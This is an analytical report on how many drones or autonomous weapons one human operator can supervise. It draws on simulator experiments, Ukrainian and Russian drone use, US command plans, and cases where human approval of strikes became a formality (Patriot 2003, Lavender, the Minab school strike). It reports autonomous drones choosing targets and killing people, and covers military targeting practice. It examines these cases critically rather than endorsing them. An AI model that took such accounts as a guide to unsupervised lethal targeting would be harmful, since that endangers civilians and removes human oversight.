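With more drones, the pilots still knew roughly how the inspection was going but knew much less about which drones were in trouble. The fleet covered about 198 points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15. There were only 532 points in total, so the drop in points per drone between ten and 15 may partly reflect a shortage of points. Judged by output alone, 15 drones were best, but one licensed pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

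The pilots made good use of being able to control drones individually, especially when they had only five and had time to improve routes. However, six pilots are too few to establish a precise limit. The experiment also didn't compare the miniature city with an ordinary screen, so it cannot show that the miniature city made them better supervisors. Some pilots had trouble selecting a moving drone in a crowded area and had to find it on a separate list. In an attack, that delay could matter more than the quality of the view.

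Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could check and command each group as a unit. OFFSET's commanders already worked in roughly this way. Together, the two trials support commanding machines in groups by default, with quick access to any single machine.

### Alerts when something goes wrong

With 15 drones, several FleetScape pilots stopped trying to improve the inspection and responded mainly to problems. This is supervision by exception, in which the operator leaves machines alone until an alert or an obvious fault needs attention. It saves time but makes the operator depend on alerts. Xu and colleagues suggest ranking alerts so that a drone with a low battery and no satellite position comes before one with a minor fault.

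An alert can also distract an operator who has already seen the problem. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested software designed to avoid this by tracking the operator's eyes. It displayed a message or a flashing box only if an important change appeared on the main map and the operator did not look at it within three seconds.

The 25 participants were students, most of them officer cadets or others with military ties. Each commanded three computer-simulated drone operators searching for missile sites along a convoy's route. Participants could hold or re-route the convoy, move drones, and call on a radar aircraft, while a separate team carried out strikes. Twice in each session, the researchers took participants away to do another task, then brought them back to a situation that needed a decision.

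Participants scored significantly higher with the alerts overall, but the result depended on the order of the sessions. Those who had the alerts second did much better with them, while those who had them first did about equally well in both sessions. Practice could explain the difference, since it would have added to the benefit of the alerts when they came second and made up for their loss when they came first. If so, the alerts helped about as much as one session of practice. Alternatively, the alerts may help only people who already know the job.

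When asked afterwards, 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed the alerts. Jei and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have influenced people unconsciously, but they say this needs more research. The alerts did not significantly change how quickly participants made their first decision after an interruption. The experiment gives some support to alerts that appear only when needed, but a force should not assume that a subtle alert would work for an operator in combat.

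Operators can receive alerts by touch as well as on a screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University watched a simulated car or drone until up to three other vehicles converged on it. Danger could come from eight directions on one level for the car and from 14 directions at three heights for the drone. Participants learned where the danger was from camera views, vibrations or both. They then described what had happened and rated their awareness and workload.

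Awareness was 0.77 standard deviations higher with the vest's vibrations alone than with camera views alone, and 0.80 higher with both. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The combination also improved people's understanding of the situation by 0.86 standard deviations. Watching the drone produced lower awareness and higher workload than watching the car, whichever signals people had, probably because they had to keep track of height as well as direction.

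Average workload for the drone was 5.4 with camera views, 5.5 with vibrations and 5.8 with both. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of signal type on workload across the car and drone trials. But their experiment had only about a 39 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it does not rule out a modest increase. Participants also rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to reflect confidence as well as knowledge. The simulation supplied every vehicle's position, so the experiment did not test the vest with faulty sensors.

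Each participant watched only one vehicle at a time. An operator with 40 drones could not use a vibration on the left shoulder without knowing which drone it referred to. Touch might work better as a signal that something needs attention, and the screen could then show the drone and the reason for the alert.

### Adding and removing drones

Most experiments keep the number of machines fixed, but in a battle some are lost and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes in two studies, with 16 and 18 volunteers recruited online. The volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated drones crossing a screen. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and they had to say which of four colours it had been. They also rated their workload from 1 to 7.

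The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by two at a time. The second used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by 4 to 16. In both, the researchers compared the results with clips in which the swarm was the same size as in the previous clip.

Small changes in swarm size had no clear effect on accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. A swarm of 10 tended to feel the same as usual or easier if it had just grown from 8, and the same or harder if it had just shrunk from 12. Some of the strain of the larger swarm seemed to persist after the extra drones had gone.

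With changes of eight or more, the difference in felt workload largely disappeared, but people became less accurate after an increase and somewhat more accurate after a decrease. Several described big jumps as stressful or disorienting. Hunt and colleagues think a sufficiently large change makes people start afresh, which would also clear any leftover strain.

The study reports no significance tests or effect sizes, and the differences after small changes in number were modest. The task was also far simpler than commanding a swarm, where software can usually report that a drone has disappeared. The results are best treated as a reason to test the effects of such changes during exercises.

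These findings support adding drones gradually but not removing them gradually. If an operator is struggling with 24 drones, it may be better to hand eight to a colleague at once than to take away two at a time. A sudden increase can also happen without being planned, for example if an enemy jams 20 of an operator's 40 drones and all 20 reconnect at once. Those drones could hold fire while the software returned them to the operator a few at a time, starting with any that have urgent problems.

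### Putting software between the commander and the drones

Even with grouped commands, one person has to coordinate the groups. Hierarchical supervision would give much of that work to software. *GURU* proposes a version in which a person sets the goals and limits, authorises important actions and deals with exceptions. A planning layer chooses a course of action and assigns roles to smaller teams. A faster layer turns those plans into movements, and each aircraft navigates and reports when it departs from the plan. Fixed rules reject a plan if, for example, too few aircraft are left to carry it out.

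An operator could then order 40 drones to watch a road and a river crossing without deciding which drones went where. If two were lost at the crossing, the software could replace them with drones from the road. The operator would need to intervene only if there were too few drones for both jobs.

The only evidence for the full proposal comes from simulations that MSBAI, the company that developed GURU, ran without human operators. In one test, at least half the team's aircraft reached their objective in 48 percent of 256 new scenarios, up from none early in training. In a separate comparison, a later version of the software raised the success rate from 56 to 70 percent, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. The software had treated keeping aircraft apart as one aim to balance against others, not as a fixed limit. MSBAI also simulated teams of 200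 aircraft, but for these it reports only how fast a computer could run the simulation.

Trials with real aircraft give some support for using a hierarchy. DARPA's earlier CODE programme showed one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. OFFSET also had a partial hierarchy, because software chose which robots would carry out an order. When that software could not tell real drones from simulated ones, the commander, who was already busy, had to choose the robots instead. A hierarchy can therefore give the operator the most work when it fails, so a force should test the operator's workload with a layer out of action as well as with everything working.

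### Did any trial test decisions to use force?

These experiments measured workload, awareness and how well people completed their missions. They did not measure whether people made good decisions about using force.

OFFSET's scenario resembled a real attack in that robots could disable enemy fighters and bombs. But printed tags marked the targets, and the software identified each one by looking up its tag's code in a table. Nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was a fighter or a civilian, or whether a target was too close to a house, so the trial left out the kind of mistake that matters most in a real attack. Adams and colleagues also expect that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload.

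Jei and colleagues chose participants and a task closer to real military operations. The participants, most of whom had military ties, had to protect a convoy while another team struck missile sites. They could help identify a threat when a drone was taking too long. But their score depended on the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes, so it did not measure whether they identified threats correctly or avoided harming civilians.

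Careless reviewing shortens the queue, and it could also improve scores for workload and awareness, because an operator who approves everything immediately has more time to keep track of the drones.

To find out how many armed drones one person can supervise, researchers would need to give trained operators target nominations whose correct answers are known. They could then count wrong approvals and wrong refusals as the number of drones rose from, say, 10 to 40. The eye tracker that Jei and colleagues used could also show whether the operator looked at an ambulance beside a tank before approving the strike, which neither a workload score nor a record of approvals can show.

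## How many systems one operator handles in current wars and forces

The best-documented ratio for armed drones in Ukraine is one pilot to as many as five bombers. One commander at Fort Campbell sent out 103 robots, but the bomber pilot has to line up each strike on a real target. Groups larger than five have also flown in combat, with software making more of the decisions.

In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, Robert Tollast of the British defence think tank RUSI calls current practice "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. One person directs several machines, but the machines do not decide together how to react to a new situation, as a true swarm would. Tollast says forces have shown swarms in live-fire trials but have not used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles,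 even with perfect autonomy. Tollast puts today's figure at 100, though this reflects what the technology allows rather than what units do in combat.

Ukrainian assessments of drone swarming differ. KSE Institute (2025), the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, credits Ukraine with fielding drones that have "swarm intelligence". Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes elements of swarm behaviour in one Ukrainian system but concludes that neither side has achieved autonomous swarm warfare at scale. These findings refine Tollast's judgement but do not overturn it.

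| Where and when | Task | Machines per operator | Who approved the strikes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, about 2024 (near Bakhmut) | Killing soldiers in a chosen area | Ten drones; number of operators unclear | Nobody approved individual targets | Combat, reportedly a one-off test |
| Ukraine, June 2025 (Operation Spiderweb) | Attacking parked bombers | 1 | Pilots chose the target groups | Combat |
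| Ukraine, 2026 (Lasar's Group) | Bombing targets 35–60 km away | Up to 5 | The pilot lined up each strike | Combat |
| Ukraine, 2026 (Swarmer's Styx) | Reconnaissance and strikes | Groups of 3, 8 or 25 | The operator set the mission and area | Combat in small groups; sizes used unclear |
| Ukraine, 2026 (Da Vinci Wolves) | Delivering cargo | A group of undisclosed size | No strikes | In use at the front |
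| United States, 2025 | Fighter pilots directing uncrewed jets | 2 | No real strikes | Exercise |

Announcements by manufacturers and procurement offices add little to these figures. The Israeli company Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. In January 2026, the Pentagon challenged companies to develop software that lets one person direct a fleet of drones from different manufacturers. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports progress but does not give the number of drones per operator, and the Pentagon will not publish the results until the challenge ends.

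### How one pilot runs five bombers

Heavy bomber drones spend most of a mission travelling. Euromaidan Press reports that a target may be more than 25 minutes' flight from the launch site. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, therefore uses route-planning software to get the bombers to their targets, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up its strike.

The fan-out formula shows why this works. Suppose each strike takes five minutes of the pilot's time and each round trip takes 50 minutes. One pilot could then handle at most 11 bombers, or seven under the 70 percent ceiling. Five bombers would take up about 45 percent of the pilot's time, which leaves some time for a second look at a doubtful target.

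The bombers must arrive at intervals, though. If all five reached their targets together, the last would have to circle for 20 minutes, draining its battery within range of enemy air defences. Staggering them avoids this but gives the enemy more warning after the first bomb falls.

Ukrainian units use a similar arrangement for supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another, fly software-calculated routes without satellite navigation, and wait for the operator to take manual control in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries or drones, so the increase could partly reflect a larger fleet.

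Handling several drones at once seems even easier for one pilot in reconnaissance. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, sells modules that let a Mavic drone fly to an observation point, work for 30 to 40 minutes and return while the pilot only turns the camera. Somebody still has to watch the video, however, and a pilot with four Mavics has four videos to watch. Handling several ground robots is harder, because cratered dirt roads are difficult for software to follow. DevDroid's robots cross only short stretches without a radio link before the operator resumes control.

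### Groups that divide up the work

A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes at the same time are a salvo. In a swarm, the drones exchange information and redistribute tasks when some are lost. Militarnyi considers Russia's mass Shahed attacks salvos because there is no public evidence that the drones reassign targets among themselves.

The Ukrainian company Swarmer's Styx software comes closer to a swarm. The operator defines the mission and target area, and the drones can divide up reconnaissance and strike roles, adjust their routes and coordinate parts of the attack without a human command for every decision. A group of 25 drones under Styx is not directly comparable with the five bombers of Lasar's Group, because the Styx operator approves a plan that may produce several strikes, while the bomber pilot takes part in each one.

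About two years ago, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, a person chose the area and the moment of launch, but nobody judged individual targets. In that case, the ratio of drones to operators measures how many drones the crew could launch, not how many it could supervise.

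Long-range strikes can have high ratios of drones to operators for a similar reason. RUSI describes one operator or ground team using a planning app to direct tens of fixed-wing drones. Most of the work happens before take-off, so a fair description of this ratio would include how long the team spent checking the targets and whether it could recall a drone.

### Last-stretch guidance and Operation Spiderweb

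Forces can also reduce the number of pilots they need without giving each one more drones to fly at once. Ukrainian companies are developing add-on software that recognises targets and handles the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot still flies one drone at a time and picks the target. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which makes such software, told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that the software makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. If so, pilots could achieve the same results with a half to a quarter as many flights.

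Last-stretch guidance is also fairly cheap. Sine Engineering's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimated that a pilot-flown night drone with this feature costs about $700, compared with $2,000 to $3,000 for one that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm. These are manufacturers' estimates, but they suggest that last-stretch guidance may save more pilots per dollar than full autonomy, while a person still chooses the target.

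Operation Spiderweb shows what this guidance can do in a carefully planned attack. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from inside Russia at air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. According to Just Security, the software could keep a drone flying after it lost its signal, and could identify and prioritise targets within the groups that the pilots had selected. For example, a pilot might select a row of bombers and the software might pick one of them. It is unclear how many drones lost their signal and had to rely on the software.

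RUSI calls the operation "swarm-like", but Militarnyi says the drones did not act as a collective. The operation used as many pilots as drones, so it is a poor precedent for giving one person a large fleet. It also took 18 months to prepare, and the main targets were large aircraft parked on military airfields. A drone that continued towards them under software control after losing contact was much less likely to hit a bus or an ambulance than one searching for tanks near a village.

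### Does Russia's V2U choose its own targets?

The claim that Russia's V2U attacks without an operator rests largely on Ukrainian intelligence, and Just Security qualifies it with the word "reportedly".

Ukraine's military intelligence has examined captured V2U drones and published details of some of their parts, including an Nvidia computer module that can run image-recognition software. The module makes it plausible that the V2U chooses its own targets but does not prove it, because the drone could also use the module to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, or to follow a target that a person had already selected. The software from an intact drone would be better evidence, as would a record of an attack in which the drone chose a target after its last contact with a person.

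Ukraine has a motive to portray Russian weapons as uncontrolled, but its troops also need accurate information about a drone that jamming cannot stop. The V2U can probably select targets. It is much less certain how often Russian crews let it do so, or how many one crew launches at a time.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, writes that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. An investigator would need to know what the crew ordered and what the software recognised to tell whether the machine chose a bad target, the crew gave a careless order, or both.

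### Fighters with uncrewed wingmen

In tests, fighter pilots have each controlled far fewer uncrewed aircraft than operators in small-drone experiments. During an air-combat scenario in a 2025 US Air Force exercise, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jets.

Two uncrewed jets could take all the time a pilot has left after other work. Suppose flying and defending the fighter takes half of the pilot's time. The 70 percent ceiling then leaves 20 percent for everything else, so if each uncrewed jet needs a tenth of the pilot's time, as the search drones did, two jets use all of it. Both workloads will also peak together, because the uncrewed jets will need decisions just when enemy aircraft threaten the pilot. Lieutenant General Cropsey's warning that operators are already overwhelmed suggests that software must improve before one pilot supervises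 more jets.

The crew of another aircraft can take over some of the decisions. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28, an uncrewed jet made by Boeing, shot down a target drone after the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the attack. An E-7A carries a mission crew as well as pilots, so the people who supervise do not also have to fly. But air forces own few of these large aircraft, and an enemy has good reason to attack them first.

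China has flown large groups of drones, but this does not show how many one person can supervise. In 2017, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together. Footage that the Chinese air force released in November 2025 showed an uncrewed GJ-11 jet flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. Neither the 2017 flight nor the footage shows who would approve an attack. RUSI also warns that popular images of Chinese swarms sometimes come from light shows, in which every movement is programmed in advance.

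### What pushes people out of moment-to-moment control

Jamming gives armies the most direct reason to let drones act alone. Armies can keep the pilot in control by replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable, which unspools behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. This is strong evidence that jamming does not force an army to give up human control. However, the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so the cable does not ease the shortage of people.

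Radio links can survive some jamming too. According to KSE Institute, Ukraine's solutions include satellite links, directional antennas and modems that use several frequency bands. Each adds cost or equipment that can fail, and satellite links also make a force dependent on the company that runs the satellites. RUSI suggests that a drone could return to its operator when it meets jamming, which keeps a person involved but may mean abandoning the attack.

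A shortage of operators makes it attractive for each one to control many drones, even where radio links work. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its latest competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*), while Tollast says the British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators. Lasar's Group stretches a small number of pilots by having them join each flight only when it needs a decision. This requires a fixed schedule and leaves less freedom to send every drone at once.

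The saving in people is also smaller than the ratio suggests, because each operator needs support from drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare. Suppose five bombers need five pilots and ten support staff. Cutting the pilots by 80 percent, from five to one, reduces the whole team by only 27 percent, from 15 people to 11. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people, because of the technical problems it creates.

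Defenders need many pilots at once when hundreds of drones arrive together. Russia mixes Shaheds with decoys to overload Ukraine's detection systems and use up its interceptors. If 300 drones crossed a region in an hour and each took five minutes of an interceptor pilot's time, Ukraine would need 25 pilots working without a pause, or 36 under the 70 percent ceiling. It could keep a person involved in each interception by training that many pilots and having software find their targets, but most of them would have little to do on a quiet night.

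The Fourth Law's software detects Shaheds at twice the range of the human eye and marks them so that the pilot knows where to fly. At 180 kilometres an hour, each extra kilometre of range gives the pilot 20 more seconds. Savanevskyi expects that by the end of 2026 Ukrainian companies will field interceptors that destroy Shaheds automatically. These would reduce the need for pilots, but each crew would have to know which friendly drones were in the area before switching an interceptor on.

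Faster drones leave defenders less time to respond, even when only one is attacking. Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 have jet engines. Against a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour, for example, an extra kilometre of detection range adds only about seven seconds. Sensors placed further forward could restore some of the lost time, but they cost money and the enemy can attack them. Alternatively, a commander can authorise interceptors in advance to attack anything fast and unidentified in a defined area of sky, much as a ship's crew switches on Phalanx and can switch it off again. The force must then keep its own aircraft out of that area or equip them to identify themselves reliably.

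Attackers rarely face the same time pressure, although the AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war shows that headquarters can demand quick approvals. If a bomber's pilot needs another two minutes to check a building, the force can usually keep the bomber in the air, which uses more battery power, or send the next one later.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is creating a headquarters that could set common rules for these ratios. The Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's 12th combatant command, a type of command that directs forces from all the services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Pentagon wants a four-star officer in charge of it by 1 October 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service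 secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, is led by Owen West, on leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. They issued a one-page planning memo on 30 November, which Vincent obtained and published details of on 2 December. Besides the 4 December deadline on career fields, the memo requires the team to consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of the year and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but West and Strasiser wrote that if it does not act in time, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

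The memo describes the command's mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare, with an emphasis on building affordable unmanned systems quickly and adapting them. Neither the quoted passages of the memo nor Hegseth's remarks in Vincent's report of the September announcement mention human supervision. The memo is a one-page schedule, which is an unlikely place for a rule on supervision, and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons applies to the command anyway. But that policy does not limit how many weapons one operator can handle, so the new command would have to decide whether to set a limit.

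In the November announcement about software for mixed fleets, Strasiser said the programme "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and that the Pentagon and industry were building capabilities to cut workload. A lower workload could give the operator longer to judge each attack, but a force could instead add machines until the operator is as busy as before.

The career fields may settle more questions than the mission statement, because the services will have to decide what people in them must know and how to test them. Hegseth also wants engineers and front-line units to adapt equipment in fast cycles. Someone will therefore need the authority to retest the ratio of systems to operators after each update and to delay any update that overloads operators, but the published plans do not assign that job.

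## How human approval becomes a formality

A rule that a person must approve every strike protects nobody if that person approves whatever the software recommends. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Mysyshyn said that in many situations the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

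This claim is hard to test. A force can easily count how often its people agree with the software, but that count is little evidence of whether they are using their own judgment.

### Why a high agreement rate says little

Suppose software nominates 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. The table compares three people who might review them.

| Reviewer | Nominations approved | Decisions that are right | Wrong targets approved |
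|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Checks carefully, refusing 8 wrong targets and 5 sound ones | 87 | 93% | 2 |
| Refuses 13 at random | 87 | About 80% | About 9 |

When 10 of the software's 100 recommended strikes are wrong, a person who approves them all without looking at any target is right 90 percent of the time. A careful reviewer who prevents eight of the wrong strikes but also refuses five correct ones is right 93 percent of the time, only three points more. A reviewer who refuses 13 strikes at random agrees with the software exactly as often as the careful one.

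A high agreement rate does not prove carelessness either. If only one nomination in 100 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99. To interpret the rate, a force has to know how many nominations were wrong, which it can learn by investigating a sample afterwards or by planting known errors.

### Four causes and the traces they leave

The simplest cause is too little time, since a reviewer can keep up with a growing queue by looking less carefully.

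More time does not help a reviewer who has no independent information. An officer who sees only the software's image, label and confidence score can check whether they agree, but not whether they are accurate.

People also check a machine's work less carefully after long experience of it being usually right. If one nomination in 1,000 is wrong and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. Checking finds nothing the rest of the time, so people sensibly put less effort into it. As the software improves, officers can therefore become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

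Officers can also feel pressure to keep pace, even when no other requests are waiting. A refusal delays colleagues, usually needs an explanation and may leave an enemy free to attack, while an approval takes one click.

Each cause should leave traces in the records, though all of them can have innocent explanations.

| Cause | What the records would show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | People approve faster than they could open the evidence, and faster still when the queue is long | Some targets are obvious |
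| No independent information | Reviewers open only the software's own file, however long they take | They checked other sources on another system |
| Long experience of a reliable machine | Refusals and review times fall over months, but later investigations find as many bad nominations as before | Practice has made the reviewers quicker, and the sample is too small to show fewer errors |
| Pressure to keep pace | Reviewers dismiss more warnings and refuse fewer targets after a commander asks for more strikes | That day's targets came from a well-checked list |

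A force can look for these patterns only if it logs what reviewers opened, how long they spent and which warnings they dismissed. The Senate committee's draft would require records of data and logic, but those records mainly cover how the target was selected, so they might not include any of this.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses ground radar and interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

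The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so the crew sees the classification rather than the aircraft itself.

The crews had few ways to check that classification. A Patriot battery can send an aircraft a coded signal, known as identification friend or foe, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the equipment for this performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. Other radars might have identified the aircraft, but the communication links and the methods for matching tracks between radars were inadequate. The board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone",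 and that even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

Training made the problem worse. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an army briefing that Government Executive obtained for *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. The British inquiry blamed a system error and a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. It also described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

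Automatic operation suited the war Patriot's designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once. But over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the two friendly aircraft it shot down were its only misclassifications, it correctly classified more than 99.99 percent of friendly flights. Yet those two aircraft made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements, the same friendly-fire rate that prompted a separate study by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A crew that accepted every classification would have been right in the other 82 percent of engagements.

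The board recommended more operator control, better identification, and better links to other radars. The last two matter at least as much as the first, because a crew with more authority but the same icons on its screen would still have had little information to judge by.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it erodes a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice they should have taken.

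Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in a 2024 experiment with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants made identifications in a national-security scenario, with advice from either a person or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn varied the task's difficulty and described the adviser as either highly competent or less so. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

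People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI could therefore make soldiers more likely to accept its mistakes. The experiment did not test that directly, because it relied on the knowledge participants already had, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too.

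In May 2026, researchers including Horowitz compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 similar members of the public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a chatbot when it was wrong, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). They were also more likely to look at the tool's confidence level for its answer.

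This is encouraging, but West Point both selects and teaches its cadets, so the gap cannot be attributed to teaching alone. Cadets are also not yet serving officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. A study at an academy also cannot reproduce the pressure on a tired officer whose commander is waiting for an answer.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people who checked facts online with help from AI gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. If officers behave the same way, they could wrongly overrule the software on targets they examine, and approve targets with little scrutiny when the software seems confident.

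### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known claim that human approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, a system Israel used to help identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

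At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 people as targets in an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes, since a militant's male relatives and neighbours would also pass. The officer in this account was short of independent information as well as time.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently examine each target to check that an attack would be lawful and within Israeli rules.

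Both sides could be partly right, because a military can require an independent examination that busy officers reduce to a glance. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the military's reply described a procedure without showing how closely people followed it. Logs showing who opened what, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but Israel holds them. Abraham's report remains influential. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held the September hearing, included it in the record, according to the notice for the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Just Security also cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

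### Maven and the strike on the Minab school

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System. Officials told Klare that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The time spent reviewing each target cannot be calculated from this rate, because many people worked in parallel. If 50 officers had shared the final reviews evenly and worked around the clock, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Five officers would have had about seven minutes per target.

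One of the strikes on that first day, 28 February, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was beside, or by some accounts inside, a Revolutionary Guard compound.

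The published accounts largely agree that US forces relied on outdated intelligence. They differ on why nobody corrected it.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the school strike in Iran was probably caused by ordinary human error, not new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the fullest version of this account, drawing on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound had probably been on a list of targets the United States had built up over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but the old images they had would have given them little reason to question the target. Newer satellite pictures showed added walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school.

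According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, investigators found that an intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other.

In a more troubling account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, officials dismissed correct warnings from the software rather than trusting it too much.

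Bloomberg's investigation put more of the blame on AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), writing in a newsletter fiercely critical of the administration. The newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than these findings by naming only AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

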